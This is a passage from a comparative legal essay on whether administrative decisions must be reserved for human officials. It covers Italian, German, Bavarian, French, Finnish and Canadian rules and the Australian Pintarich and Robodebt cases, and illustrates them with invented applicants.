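Gallone bases his principle on general provisions of the Italian Constitution, whose drafters had no reason to consider computers. *G. Gallone, Riserva di umanità e funzioni amministrative* (De Luca, 2023), a review, explains that he reads Articles 2 and 3, on the person and on equality, as forbidding the state to put a human being on the same level as a machine. He also relies on Article 28, which ties the liability of public bodies to the personal responsibility of their officials. If no official made the decision, the authority might still pay damages, but nobody would answer for it in any other way. Gallone regards this as a gap in protection. The Council of Europe's solution, which treats an automated decision as if officials had made it, would not close this gap, because no official actually made the decision.

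In practice, Gallone's reserve depends on the official whom Italian law already puts in charge of each administrative procedure, who decides whether to adopt or reject the software's result. He argues that the software is useful even when its result is rejected, because the official has still learned something from it. If nobody made that choice, the decision is unlawful but not void. A court can annul it, and the authority can withdraw it or make it again properly. Until then it stands, so the authority faces no consequences for a breach if the person affected does not complain.

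As De Luca presents it, the ban covers any administrative function that an authority fully automates, including routine tax bills as well as residence permits. Such a broad ban is hard to accept, because it isn't obvious that using software to pay child benefit correctly within seconds injures anyone's dignity, or that making people wait three weeks for a clerk to confirm the payment would protect it. The argument is much more persuasive when a decision requires evaluating a person, such as whether a claimant deserves help or a parent can cope.

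Two years after the book, Gallone (2025) explained in *L'improcrastinabile esigenza di tracciare una via "italiana" per l'intelligenza artificiale* why he did not expect EU law to be enough. The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, and it has a general entry for the courts but none for administrative decisions. The EU legislature considered an amendment to add one but did not adopt it. Gallone concluded that the oversight rule would not cover most administrative uses of AI, and that national law had to cover them.

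### Oversight and reserve

Davide Ragone, a legal adviser at the Italian Senate, argues in *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica* (2026) that even a wider oversight rule would not amount to a reserve. He points out that human oversight governs who monitors a system, what training they have and when they must intervene, whereas a reserve limits what an authority may delegate to the system at all, however well it is monitored.

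Ponce Solé proposes a formula for oversight, adapted from the American judge Learned Hand. The authority should spend at least *c* = *p* × *D* on care, where *p* is the probability of harm and *D* its severity. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant €6,000 and the system gets 2 refusals in 100 wrong, the authority should spend at least €120 on checking each refusal. If engineers reduce the errors to 1 in 1,000, the figure drops to €6. Under such an oversight rule, people may reasonably check a better machine less, whereas under a reserve the official has the same job at either error rate.

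Ragone would apply the reserve to decisions that affect fundamental rights and require someone to weigh conflicting interests or consider particular circumstances. He argues that these decisions are lawful only if a human exercises judgment. He sees Italian case law as tending this way, which is a generous reading, since the Council of State accepted automation even of discretionary decisions in 2019. He admits that the unity of the case law is partly a reconstruction in hindsight. Law 132/2025 supports his position better because it limits AI to an assisting role. Pedraza Córdoba, in *Reserva de humanidad y administraciones públicas*, more modestly treats the reserve as just one way of organising decisions between people and machines.

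### Four tests and a residence permit

Ragone recognizes that an office could formally comply with a rule reserving decisions for humans just by having someone sign them. He therefore proposes four conditions for a decision to be really human. The official must have understood the system's limits, critically assessed its output in light of the case, been able in practice to depart from it, and taken full legal responsibility.

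In an invented case, Rosa, a care worker who has lived in the country for eleven years, applies to renew her residence permit. The migration office may refuse anyone who has spent more than six months abroad, but must weigh the person's ties to the country and the reason for the absence. Rosa was away for nine months. A machine-learning model scores her application 82 out of 100 and recommends refusal. Her file contains a letter from a foreign hospital confirming that she was nursing her dying father. The case goes to an official named Karl.

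Karl can understand the system without following the mathematics. He needs to know that the model was trained on earlier officials' decisions, and that it takes in dates and permit types but not attached letters. He can learn from the 82 what usually happened to people with long absences, but not why Rosa was away.

To exercise judgment, the official has to read the letter and consider whether Rosa's nine months at a sickbed mean that she has moved her life elsewhere. He might still refuse, for example because she had sold her flat and resigned from her job before she left. An official who agrees with the machine's decision can still pass the test, provided that he reached that view himself.

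Karl's ability to dissent depends more on the office than on him. His screen has a button for departing from the recommendation. If pressing it opens a two-page form, requires his supervisor's consent and puts him behind on a target of forty files a day, he will rarely press it. The office's records would show how often anyone pressed it in the past year.

Responsibility differs from the other conditions because Karl takes it on by signing, even if he read nothing, so it cannot distinguish a real decision from a rubber stamp. It is better understood as something that the other conditions justify. It is fair to blame Karl for a bad refusal only if he knew what the score meant, thought about the case and could have decided otherwise, because without these he had no real choice.

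The tests are stricter than Italy's rule of non-exclusivity, because Ragone requires that the official has actually exercised judgment. He presents his criterion as one that courts can verify, but they can do so only partly, because judgment happens in someone's head. A court could still look for evidence of judgment, such as how long the file was open, whether anyone opened the hospital letter and what Karl wrote about it.

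### Whether the reserve survives better machines

If machines are excluded because they do the work badly, the exclusion should shrink as they improve. Ponce Solé more or less accepts this. He mentions a 2019 proposal by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and a co-author to give machines a sense of their own vulnerability, from which feelings and perhaps empathy might develop. He treats the idea as a hypothesis, and in 2023 he expected no change in the short or medium term.

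Ponce Solé's claim about abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation, has become outdated much faster. He infers what a system can do from how engineers built it, arguing that a model that learned by induction can only perform induction. Yet language models now routinely propose explanations for incomplete evidence, for instance when they trace a fault in a program they have never seen, and it is hard to call this anything but abduction. He also quotes the view that abduction is impossible without empathy. If that is right, machines that perform abduction must have some form of empathy; otherwise, he loses the link between his premises about abduction and empathy. His appeal to precaution still has some force because it puts the burden of proof on the authority that wants to automate, which is sensible when one error can recur in thousands of cases.

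Gallone's argument from dignity does not depend on error rates, but it too relies on a premise about what machines cannot do. He thinks moral judgment requires consciousness, so a system that wrote flawless moral reasoning would not satisfy him, though a conscious one might. Because there is no agreed test for consciousness, better performance cannot refute the argument, and its defenders cannot easily prove it. One could instead argue, without any premise about machines, that people are entitled to have a fellow human judge them. No improvement in machines could refute that claim, but its defenders would have to explain why the entitlement should prevail when the human makes more mistakes, and Rosa might well prefer the right answer.

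Reserving decisions for humans can also be defended on democratic grounds. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) observes that authorities increasingly exercise discretion in advance, when they design the algorithm, and that this raises questions of legitimacy and democratic control. These questions remain however capable the system is. But they are reasons for a public debate and a statute rather than a human decision in each case, since the officials who decide cases are not elected. A parliament that can give a power to officials can presumably let them use software to exercise it, as Ponce Solé concedes by making an exception for express legislation. On democratic grounds, then, humans must keep the choice of whether to automate.

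Answerability becomes harder to secure as machines improve. McCann, whom Ponce Solé cites, warns that officials who leave discretion to machines will be tempted to hide behind them. A system that is nearly always right makes this worse, because an official needs a very good explanation for departing from it and none for following it. Somebody can still answer for the system as a whole, such as the head of the office who approved it. This may be enough for a bound decision, since that person can point to the statute and the facts. But in a discretionary decision, the legislature left a choice open. If Rosa asks why the choice went against her, the office can tell her that the model gave her absence more weight than her ties. That describes what happened, but no one in the office need regard it as a reason for the decision. Answerability therefore supports reserving for humans the discretionary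 decisions that have serious consequences. This reserve is much narrower than Gallone's ban, and the argument for it doesn't depend on Ponce Solé's account of what machines lack.

### Objections from law and from practice

Some administrative lawyers see no need for a reserve. Gamero, quoted by Ponce Solé, argues that the law grants discretion so that authorities can adapt to circumstances, and that a well-designed algorithm may be the best way to do so in a given field. Huergo also considers statistical AI possible in principle where the law leaves a margin. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue that AI decision systems can satisfy EU public law if a fairly detailed legal basis defines what the system may do and the authority gives detailed reasons, especially about the data it used.

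Pilving's comments on a 2022 Estonian bill contain a reply to Gamero. The bill would have let authorities automate discretion where internal guidelines could specify it adequately. Pilving objected that the algorithm's answer can only be provisional, and that the authority must be able, and obliged, to depart from it when a case has features that the guidelines' drafters did not consider. This shows that somebody has to catch the unforeseen cases, but not that somebody has to decide every case. Catching them requires looking for them, however, and a program that does not read letters will not flag Rosa's letter as important.

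Defenders of automation also point out that human decisions are inconsistent and biased. Two officials with Rosa's file might reach opposite results, and she would never know that she had received the wrong one. Ponce Solé replies that machine-learning systems take on bias from their data and from the people who select them, that they favour the status quo because they are trained on past data, and that a single bug affects many more people than one bad official does. These points are true, but they do not show that officials decide better.

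A more useful reply is that officials can keep the reserved decisions while the office uses software to check their work. A program could report, for example, that one official refuses twice as many comparable applicants as his colleagues do. If careful comparison showed that a system still treated applicants more fairly than officials with this help, a reserve based on the system's incapacity could no longer be defended.

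Where to draw the boundary is a problem for every version of the proposal except a total ban. Ferrari Zumbini considers the division between bound and discretionary acts no longer adequate and proposes classifying decisions as human, automated or hybrid. This classification describes who took part in a decision but doesn't settle who should.

Ponce Solé would reserve a very wide range of decisions, since he counts technical assessments as discretion, along with some vague statutory terms that call for a value judgment. Ragone's criterion of fundamental rights would select different decisions. The refusal of Maria's benefit is a bound decision but threatens her livelihood, while a permit for café tables on a pavement is discretionary and rarely changes anyone's life. A legislature could avoid much of the difficulty by listing each reserved decision. The list would be somewhat arbitrary in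 borderline cases, but officials and applicants would know which decisions were reserved.

Of the objections to the proposal, delay affects applicants most directly. Suppose Rosa's office receives 30,000 renewal applications a year and a proper assessment takes half an hour. The office would need 15,000 hours of work a year, or nine to ten officials working 1,600 hours each. If it has only four, they can properly assess 12,800 applications and leave 17,200 people waiting, some of whom will lose jobs because they cannot show an employer a valid permit. Or they can decide every case by spending less than thirteen minutes on each, but then the human decision starts to become a formality.

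The office could let software grant the clear applications and leave every possible refusal to a person. If 24,000 of the 30,000 are clear, the four officials would have about an hour for each of the remaining 6,000. This approach does not work where people compete for the same thing, as the Italian teachers did, because granting one application means refusing another. For permits and benefits without a quota, software could clear most of the queue without refusing anyone. Gallone's ban would still forbid this, and so would Ponce Solé's wherever granting a permit involves discretion, unless a statute made an exception.

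Even in a well-staffed office, an official may merely sign what the system produces. Gallone's (2024) article on the courts, *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell'IA Act*, warns of automation bias and hopes for an "augmented" human judgment. Ragone answers that an official who routinely approves the output violates the reserve, whatever is recorded in the file. By his definition that is correct, but Rosa would have to prove it. If she asked a court to annul a refusal that nobody had really decided, the office would produce a letter with Karl's name on it. Unless the office must also show what Karl did with her file, she cannot know whether he opened it.

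## When the law allows a decision with no human: Germany, France, Finland and Canada

If Rosa cannot find out whether Karl opened her file, a legislature might reasonably prefer to remove his role and admit that a machine decides. Germany, France, Finland and Canada all allow this for some administrative decisions, but they set different limits. In Germany, the limit depends on whether the authority has a choice to make, in France on whether it controls the algorithm and can explain it, and in Finland on whether people wrote the rules beforehand and can answer for them. Canada grades each system by the harm it could do.

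An invented rent subsidy shows how much these tests differ. A household qualifies if its income averaged no more than €1,800 a month over the past three months, and the subsidy is the rent minus 30 per cent of that income. The office may also pay someone above the limit if a refusal would cause particular hardship. Paul earns €1,500 a month and pays €900 in rent, so he receives €450. Nadia pays the same rent but averages €1,850, and she spends €260 a month on taxis to a dialysis clinic. If the office accepts her hardship claim, she receives €345; otherwise she receives nothing. Paul's award is a bound decision, while Nadia's case is discretionary because the rule uses the word "may".

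### Germany: automation where the authority has no choice

Since 2017, § 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an online copy of the Act, gives the full wording. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), unlike discretion, concerns whether the facts satisfy a rule's conditions. German courts largely defer to the authority on a few kinds of evaluation, such as exam marks or the appraisal of a civil servant.

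§ 35a does not itself authorise fully automated decisions, so a separate legal provision must permit them in each field. Public broadcasters have one for notices about the household fee that funds them. That provision, published by Gesetze Bayern as *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the exclusion of decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment.

Suppose a German city runs the rent subsidy under a state act that copies § 35a, and has the permission the act requires. Software alone can award Paul his €450, but it cannot refuse Nadia, because a refusal means that the office has declined to use its power to help her. If the office must consider hardship in every case, every refusal above the limit needs an official, and software can issue only awards. The city could avoid this by requiring a separate application for hardship relief, as with the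 broadcasting fee. The program would then lawfully refuse Nadia at once, and she would have to know that she could apply again.

A companion rule softens the effect by requiring authorities to consider facts that a person reports, that matter in the individual case, and that the automatic procedure would miss. The federal Act has this duty in § 24, and the bill on Baden-Württemberg's own § 35a, which went before the state parliament, included it too. The authority therefore has to consider Nadia's letter about dialysis. The German tax code offers a practical way to do this by giving taxpayers a free-text field on the return, where any entry sends the case to an official. But these rules only protect people who know which facts matter, so an applicant who never mentions the taxis gains nothing from them.

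The rule is weakest if the hardship clause reads "must" instead of "may". An office that *must* pay whenever a refusal would cause particular hardship has no discretion. It probably has no margin of assessment either, because German courts normally decide for themselves whether a vague statutory term fits the facts. As worded, § 35a would then let software decide whether dialysis and €260 in taxi fares amount to particular hardship. The case needs as much judgment as it did under "may", but a court now has the final say on it, and the German test depends on who has the final say.

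The strict test in § 35a applies to general administration, but two of the fields with the most mass decisions follow looser rules. Germany's housing benefit falls under the Social Code and income tax under the tax code. Both codes allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and neither explicitly excludes discretionary decisions.

The German states have also begun to diverge. In September 2025, a draft on the Beteiligungsportal Baden-Württemberg, the state's consultation website, proposed letting authorities issue decisions with AI only where they have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides from a centre for digital government, outlines a text for Hesse that bars AI from discretionary decisions except where the authority's practice is settled.

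A Bavarian bill of 15 July 2026, the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), goes much further. It adds a sentence to the state's procedure act that allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means, without either of the conditions in § 35a. The state government's explanatory notes cite the constitution, EU law and Bavaria's Digital Act as limits. Under the Digital Act, authorities must regularly check automatic systems for suitability, objectivity and economy, must protect the use of AI with suitable controls and legal remedies, and may enforce an automated decision immediately only if a statute authorises it. The notes also cite the GDPR, which lets national law permit automated decisions if that law provides suitable safeguards. It is debatable whether such general provisions are enough.

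The state parliament passed the act on 2 December 2026, with the votes of the governing CSU and Free Voters. According to the weekly Bayerische Staatszeitung, the act will in principle allow AI to make discretionary decisions in every kind of procedure. Florian Herrmann, the minister heading the state chancellery, named grants, procurement, the licensing of markets and simple building permits as the most sensible first uses. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the act a blank cheque for AI. Horst Arnold of the SPD predicted a flood of lawsuits that would only move the bureaucracy into the courts. Herrmann replied that AI bases decisions on broader knowledge, and that courts also overturn decisions made by people.

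He is right about people, but the judges who would hear those lawsuits had raised a different problem. In July, the Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen (2026), the association of Bavaria's administrative judges, doubted that an AI system working with probabilities could properly weigh an individual case or supply the reasons the law requires. When a court reviews a discretionary decision, it examines the considerations behind it. The association asked which considerations the court should examine if nobody knows how the system reached its result. This problem remains even if the system rarely makes mistakes. A language model could write Nadia a fluent paragraph of reasons, but the court would still need grounds for believing that those reasons led to the refusal.

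Like Bavaria, Austria is loosening its rules. Its lower house voted in September 2026 for a general legal basis for fully automated decisions, as APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports. Germany's federal government announced in June that it wanted to bring a bill developing the federal Administrative Procedure Act to cabinet by the end of the year (Bundesregierung, 2026). Among other things, the bill is to cover permits that count as granted once a deadline passes. It is uncertain whether it will change § 35a.

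### France: an algorithm the authority can explain

In 2018 the French parliament allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, without limiting this to bound decisions. A group of senators referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect. They objected that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations, and that self-learning programs might apply rules the administration did not know. The Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It ruled that an algorithm may assess a person's situation only under rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance, and that the authority may still apply only existing law.

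The Council attached several conditions. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and must explain its main features to the person on request. If a protected secret prevents that explanation, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. The secret itself stays protected, whereas the Italian Council of State overrode trade secrets. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever handles the appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm either. The authority may not fully automate a decision that uses sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin.

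For learning systems, the most important condition is control (*maîtrise*). The authority must control the processing and any changes in it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it worked in their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation may not be the sole basis of a decision. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, mention the view that this makes France quite restrictive. However, the restriction does not rule out a model that engineers train once, freeze and submit for approval, because such a model does not revise its own rules. The authority could use it if it could also explain the result in detail, which is likely to be the harder condition to meet with a black-box model.

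According to Ferrari Zumbini, the authority must tell a person who asks how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters it applied to the person's situation and how it weighted them, and which operations it carried out. A decision without the required notice is void.

A French office could in principle let software decide hardship claims too, if it first defined hardship, for instance as extra costs of at least 15 per cent of income. Nadia's taxis come to 14 per cent, so the program would otherwise refuse her claim, but the claim depends on health data about her dialysis, so a person has to decide it. If she had spent the same €260 a month on repairing flood damage, the software could have refused her claim without human involvement. The condition on health data exists to protect privacy, which is why it is odd as a rule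 about hardship.

Under an older doctrine that helps the flood victim, French authorities may adopt guidelines for their discretion but must still examine whether individual circumstances justify a departure. Since the Council held that an algorithm may apply only existing law, this duty still binds the office, which would breach it by using a program that cannot depart from its threshold. To benefit from this, the applicant would have to challenge the refusal, and an internal appeal would at least bring in a human.

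### Finland: written rules and named people

Finland's rules arose from a problem of personal liability. Section 118 of the Finnish constitution makes every civil servant individually liable, including criminally, for his or her acts in office, but a program cannot be prosecuted. Mäntylä and colleagues recount that before the reform, two authorities tried to solve this by designating who would be liable. The immigration service proposed to make the manager of its services liable for automated decisions, but the parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected this as formal and artificial. The tax administration assigned liability to "process owners", but the Parliamentary Ombudsman found the connection too indirect to satisfy the constitution. Both the Committee and the Ombudsman called for general legislation, which parliament passed in 2023.

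A new chapter of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act allows software to decide a case only if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The program must follow rules that people drew up in advance. Machine learning therefore may not make the decision, although the legal scholar Suksi, cited by Mäntylä and colleagues, thinks that authorities may still use it for support.

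This suits the hardship clause better than the German test does, because someone has to consider the dialysis and the taxi fares whether the office "may" or "must" pay. The office can still automate the rest. An official decides whether Nadia's situation is a hardship and enters yes or no, then the program calculates the €345 and issues the decision.

But the authority decides in advance which cases need consideration. Mäntylä and colleagues report that some Finnish researchers find this latitude troubling, partly because it is hard to tell whether certain statutory phrases give the authority discretion. An office might decide that there is nothing to consider when an applicant is above the limit and has not ticked a hardship box. Nadia would then face the same problem as she would with Germany's separate application.

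Before it starts using such a process, the authority must formally decide to deploy it and publish that decision. Introducing a program is therefore an official act with a date and an author, whereas in Denmark Roehl and Crompvoets found managers who assumed that the IT unit was responsible. The Act on Information Management in Public Administration requires the authority to document the rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful, and to show how it has made sure that they do not discriminate. The authority must also test the system, monitor the quality of the results, and record who carries out each task in preparation, decision-making and quality control. Many people who build and maintain these systems are not civil servants, so parliament extended the criminal liability of civil servants to them for this work.

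A person can ask for a free human review of an automated decision, unless the decision simply grants what they applied for. Software may not decide the review, with narrow exceptions in areas such as taxation, and the person can usually go to court afterwards. Hungary, the other country that Mäntylä and colleagues studied, gives applicants five days to ask the authority to re-examine the case in its full procedure.

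Finland has in effect replaced responsibility for the single case with responsibility for the system. Suppose the program wrongly counts a €60 monthly refund of heating costs as part of Nadia's income. Without it she averages €1,790 and qualifies, just as Paul does. The record would show who wrote the income rule and who tested it, and they could be asked why they included refunds. They are more responsible for the error than a caseworker who approved Nadia's refusal among eighty others that afternoon, and far more than a manager who is liable for everything but worked on none of it. Ferrari Zumbini describes a similar shift in Estonia, where an official can breach their duties just by choosing an algorithm that is too opaque or unreliable.

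This is a good answer to section 118 as long as the decision really is bound. If the rules and the data are right, the result is right, and nobody else needs to answer for it. It works less well when everyone did their own task properly but the outcome is still harsh because of a fact none of them foresaw. Under the Finnish rules, such a case should never have reached the program. If it did, nobody considers it until the review, which Nadia has to request.

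### Canada: more human involvement as the stakes rise

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades systems by their impact, whether the decisions are bound or discretionary. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued it in 2019 and has revised it since. It applies to federal departments, not provinces or cities, and covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. Before putting a system into use, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels, and publishes the result.

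| Level | Likely effects on rights, health or economic interests | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system may |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human |

Suppose a federal department ran the rent subsidy. It could make up for a wrongful refusal by paying the arrears, but it could not easily undo an eviction that followed, so the system might be rated Level II or Level III. At Level III, an official would have to decide even Paul's case, which only requires a subtraction. At Level II, the directive would let the software refuse Nadia, including on the question of hardship. She would then have to rely on general administrative law, under which Canadian courts, like English ones, do not allow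 an authority to fetter its discretion. The directive would be harder for her to enforce because it is an instruction to departments, not a statute.

Conversely, the Canadian test can protect people whose cases the German test lets a program decide. Maria, whose parental leave was recorded in the wrong register, received a bound decision that threatened her livelihood. § 35a would have allowed a program to issue it. If a Canadian department had placed such a system at Level III, an official would have had to make the decision, though this would have helped Maria only if the official had looked beyond the nine months shown on the screen.

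Departments can also lower their own score. The questionnaire gives each system a risk score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum points, and Level III begins at 51 per cent. Departments earn separate points for mitigation, such as consultation and testing, and those with at least 80 per cent of these points may reduce their risk score by 15 per cent. This lowers a score of 55 to about 47, which moves the system to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the decision. Rewarding mitigation is reasonable because it makes systems safer on average, but it does little for applicants whose circumstances the designers did not foresee, who most need a human to decide their case.

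The directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else the head of the department names, responsible for meeting its requirements. The Finnish immigration service proposed a similar arrangement, which failed because of section 118. Canada has no such provision, so one senior official can answer for a whole system without having worked on any part of it.

### Discretion exercised in advance

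Ferrari Zumbini criticizes the old division between bound and discretionary decisions because automation changes *when* an authority exercises its discretion. Her example is a hospital waiting list. An official used to weigh age, severity and other factors for each patient. To automate the list, the authority has to fix the weight of each factor for everyone before the first patient appears. The choice is now made at the start of the procedure instead of the end, often by an IT specialist instead of a civil servant.

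The hardship threshold is a choice of this kind. Nadia fails if it is set at 15 per cent of income and succeeds if it is set at 10 per cent. Whoever sets the figure decides her case without knowing about her, and may think of it as a technical detail. Ferrari Zumbini warns that political choices may be hidden in code without public debate, and that the program may then apply them too rigidly. In her example, a municipality asks a company to optimise its bus routes. Moving one stop by 900 metres may improve the network but make the service worse for some residents. If the municipality receives only one plan, a technician has probably decided how to weigh these effects. She suggests that the municipality ask for several plans that weigh them differently, and choose among them.

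A city council could choose a hardship threshold in the same way, by comparing three possible figures and the number of households each would help. That would be clearly better than leaving the choice to the supplier. But it would settle only the general rule, and somebody would still have to notice that Nadia might be an exception.

§ 35a seems to avoid this criticism, since an authority that may not automate discretionary decisions cannot move its discretion into the code. Aragon, in Spain, adopted a similar ban in 2021. Ferrari Zumbini herself calls such limits wise where value judgments are involved, but regrets that they rule out many uses of automation in social policy and resource allocation.

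In practice the German rule is less secure. Whether the heating refund counts as income has one correct answer, which a court can determine, so the office has no discretion and § 35a allows the program to decide. But until somebody sues, the programmer's reading applies to every tenant in the city. Strictly, this is interpretation rather than discretion, and a defender of § 35a could fairly say that Ferrari Zumbini's argument does not apply to it. The "must" version of the hardship clause is harder to defend. To automate it, the office has to turn "particular hardship" into a number. That is a value judgment by any ordinary standard, but § 35a permits it because the courts make the final decision.

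The Hessian exception for settled practice raises a related problem. Even an office that has used 15 per cent as the threshold for years still has a choice. German law obliges it to treat like cases alike, but it may depart from its practice when a case gives it a reason to, and a program that applies only the practice will not detect that reason.

Ferrari Zumbini's criticism therefore shows that the absence of discretion is a poor guide to whether a case needs thought, but not that Germany was wrong to keep people in charge of discretionary decisions. Finland's criterion of case-by-case consideration is better, because it depends on what the case requires and because named people have to answer for the rules. Bavaria has dropped the German criterion without adopting the Finnish one. Unlike French law, its new sentence does not require anyone to write the criteria in advance. It also does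 not require a record of who wrote them. If a Bavarian office applied the hardship clause using a model trained on its earlier decisions, a council might have no threshold to debate, only a pattern in those decisions.

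## Australia: automated letters and debts that no official decided

Australia has no general rule like Germany's § 35a or Finland's chapter on automated decisions. Federal agencies rely on provisions scattered across individual statutes and on ordinary administrative law, so the courts have had to work out what follows when a computer produces a result that no official has thought about. In one case, the tax office could go back on its letter because nobody had decided what it appeared to communicate. In another, the government collected hundreds of thousands of welfare debts that nobody had properly established. (All sums below are in Australian dollars.)

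### The payout figure

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office $1,156,787.72. About $821,000 was income tax for four years in which he had filed late, and about $335,000 was interest on that tax. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart with authority to grant it.

The two men spoke by phone in early December. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich was to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that once he had paid, it would all be over and done with. He asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

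The letter of 8 December said the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It described the sum as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on the last day.

Celantano had keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated the letter and sent it from another location. He did not read it before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got in. In May 2015 the office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. In August it told Pintarich that it had issued the December letter in error. A year after the first refusal it waived part of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to borrow.

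Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive interest when it wrote to him in December 2014, and could not use it again to waive less. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle both tax and interest. On that reading, the office had forgiven $317,672, but the judges disagreed about whether anyone had decided to forgive it.

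### Whether a decision needs a mental process

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay. He had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he could waive no more than $75,000. Nobody else was considering the request. Therefore, nobody had used the power to waive the interest, whatever the letter appeared to communicate.

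The wording of the power supports the majority. In a case like Pintarich's, the statute allows a waiver only if the Commissioner of Taxation is "satisfied" of certain things, for example that special circumstances make it fair and reasonable. An official who has not considered whether these conditions are met can hardly be satisfied that they are. The majority noted this as a possible further ground but did not need to rely on it. Their rule also prevents the loss of public money through a stray sentence in a template.

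Their precedent is weaker support. They took the two-part definition from a 1999 refugee case, in which a tribunal member signed a decision and the applicant's adviser sent more submissions later the same day. Everyone accepted that the member had thought about the case, so the court had to determine only when his conclusion became final.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, accepted the definition as a fair general description of deciding, but thought it might be rapidly becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was dealing with the request and meant to send a letter. Kerr considered this the same as if Celantano had dictated a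 letter and signed a wrongly typed version without checking it.

Kerr also relied on a case in which two organisers had asked the Shire of Broome, in Western Australia, for permits to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The shire granted one permit, and the court held that the shire had thereby refused the other, even without considering a refusal. The majority thought those facts unusual, but accepted that their own definition might not apply to every issue.

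The tax office could have accepted that the letter was a decision, or at least looked like one in law, and argued that a serious legal error entitled it to decide again. The court would then have had to examine the error. The office chose instead to argue that there had never been a decision, so the case became an inquiry into what Celantano had been thinking.

That gives the agency a considerable advantage, because the citizen has only the letter, while the agency supplies the evidence about what the official was thinking. The agency can even benefit from an official's carelessness. If Celantano had read the letter and let it go out, the office would have found it much harder to deny that he had made a decision. The majority replied that such mismatches would be rare and that an agency would usually need evidence to prove one. Kerr doubted they would stay rare as officials and software came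 to depend on each other more, and he was probably right.

Requiring a mental process can also help the person affected. If Karl refused Rosa's residence permit without opening her file, she could argue that nobody had decided her application. Winning would remove the refusal, but she would still have no permit. The judges did not specify how much thought is enough, and neither does Italy's Law 132.

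### Who bears the loss

Pintarich bore most of the loss. He still owed the interest he thought he had settled, and the court ordered him to pay the tax office's costs of the appeal. His accountant had told the office that he could not borrow any more, and that his bank had lent him the money only because of the letter. Nobody had raised the bank's position in court, but Kerr pointed out that the bank might suffer too, since it had lent on the assurance that the payout figure was the whole debt.

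Pintarich might also have shifted the loss to the tax office by arguing contract or estoppel. The contract argument was that the office had offered to accept a sum and he had paid it. Estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement on which another person has relied. The judges raised both arguments at the appeal hearing, but all three refused Pintarich's request to add them to his case, because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at the trial. The case therefore leaves open whether a person can hold an agency to a letter that is not a decision.

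The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and that people might be unable to rely on official letters. In its favour, the office had sent Pintarich three account statements between the letter and his payment, all showing a growing balance. But Celantano could have prevented the loss by reading a short letter, while neither Pintarich nor his bank could have known what had happened in the template. It would be fairer for the agency to bear the loss, because it chose to send letters unread.

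### Twenty-six equal fortnights

The federal scheme to recover welfare payments popularly known as Robodebt ran in its main form from 2016 to 2019. Unlike Pintarich, many people in the scheme had not discussed their case with an official before the government claimed money from them.

The benefits at issue depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures often covered a whole year. Robodebt spread those figures evenly over the fortnights. *Automated decision-making*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, explains that the scheme compared these averages with the wages people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, and raised debts based on the difference.

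The fault is easiest to see in an invented case with simplified rates. Dana is a casual fruit picker. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. In the other 13 she has no work, correctly reports no earnings and receives $500 a fortnight, a total of $6,500. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

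| Dana's 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $650 |
| Alleged debt | $0 | $5,850 |

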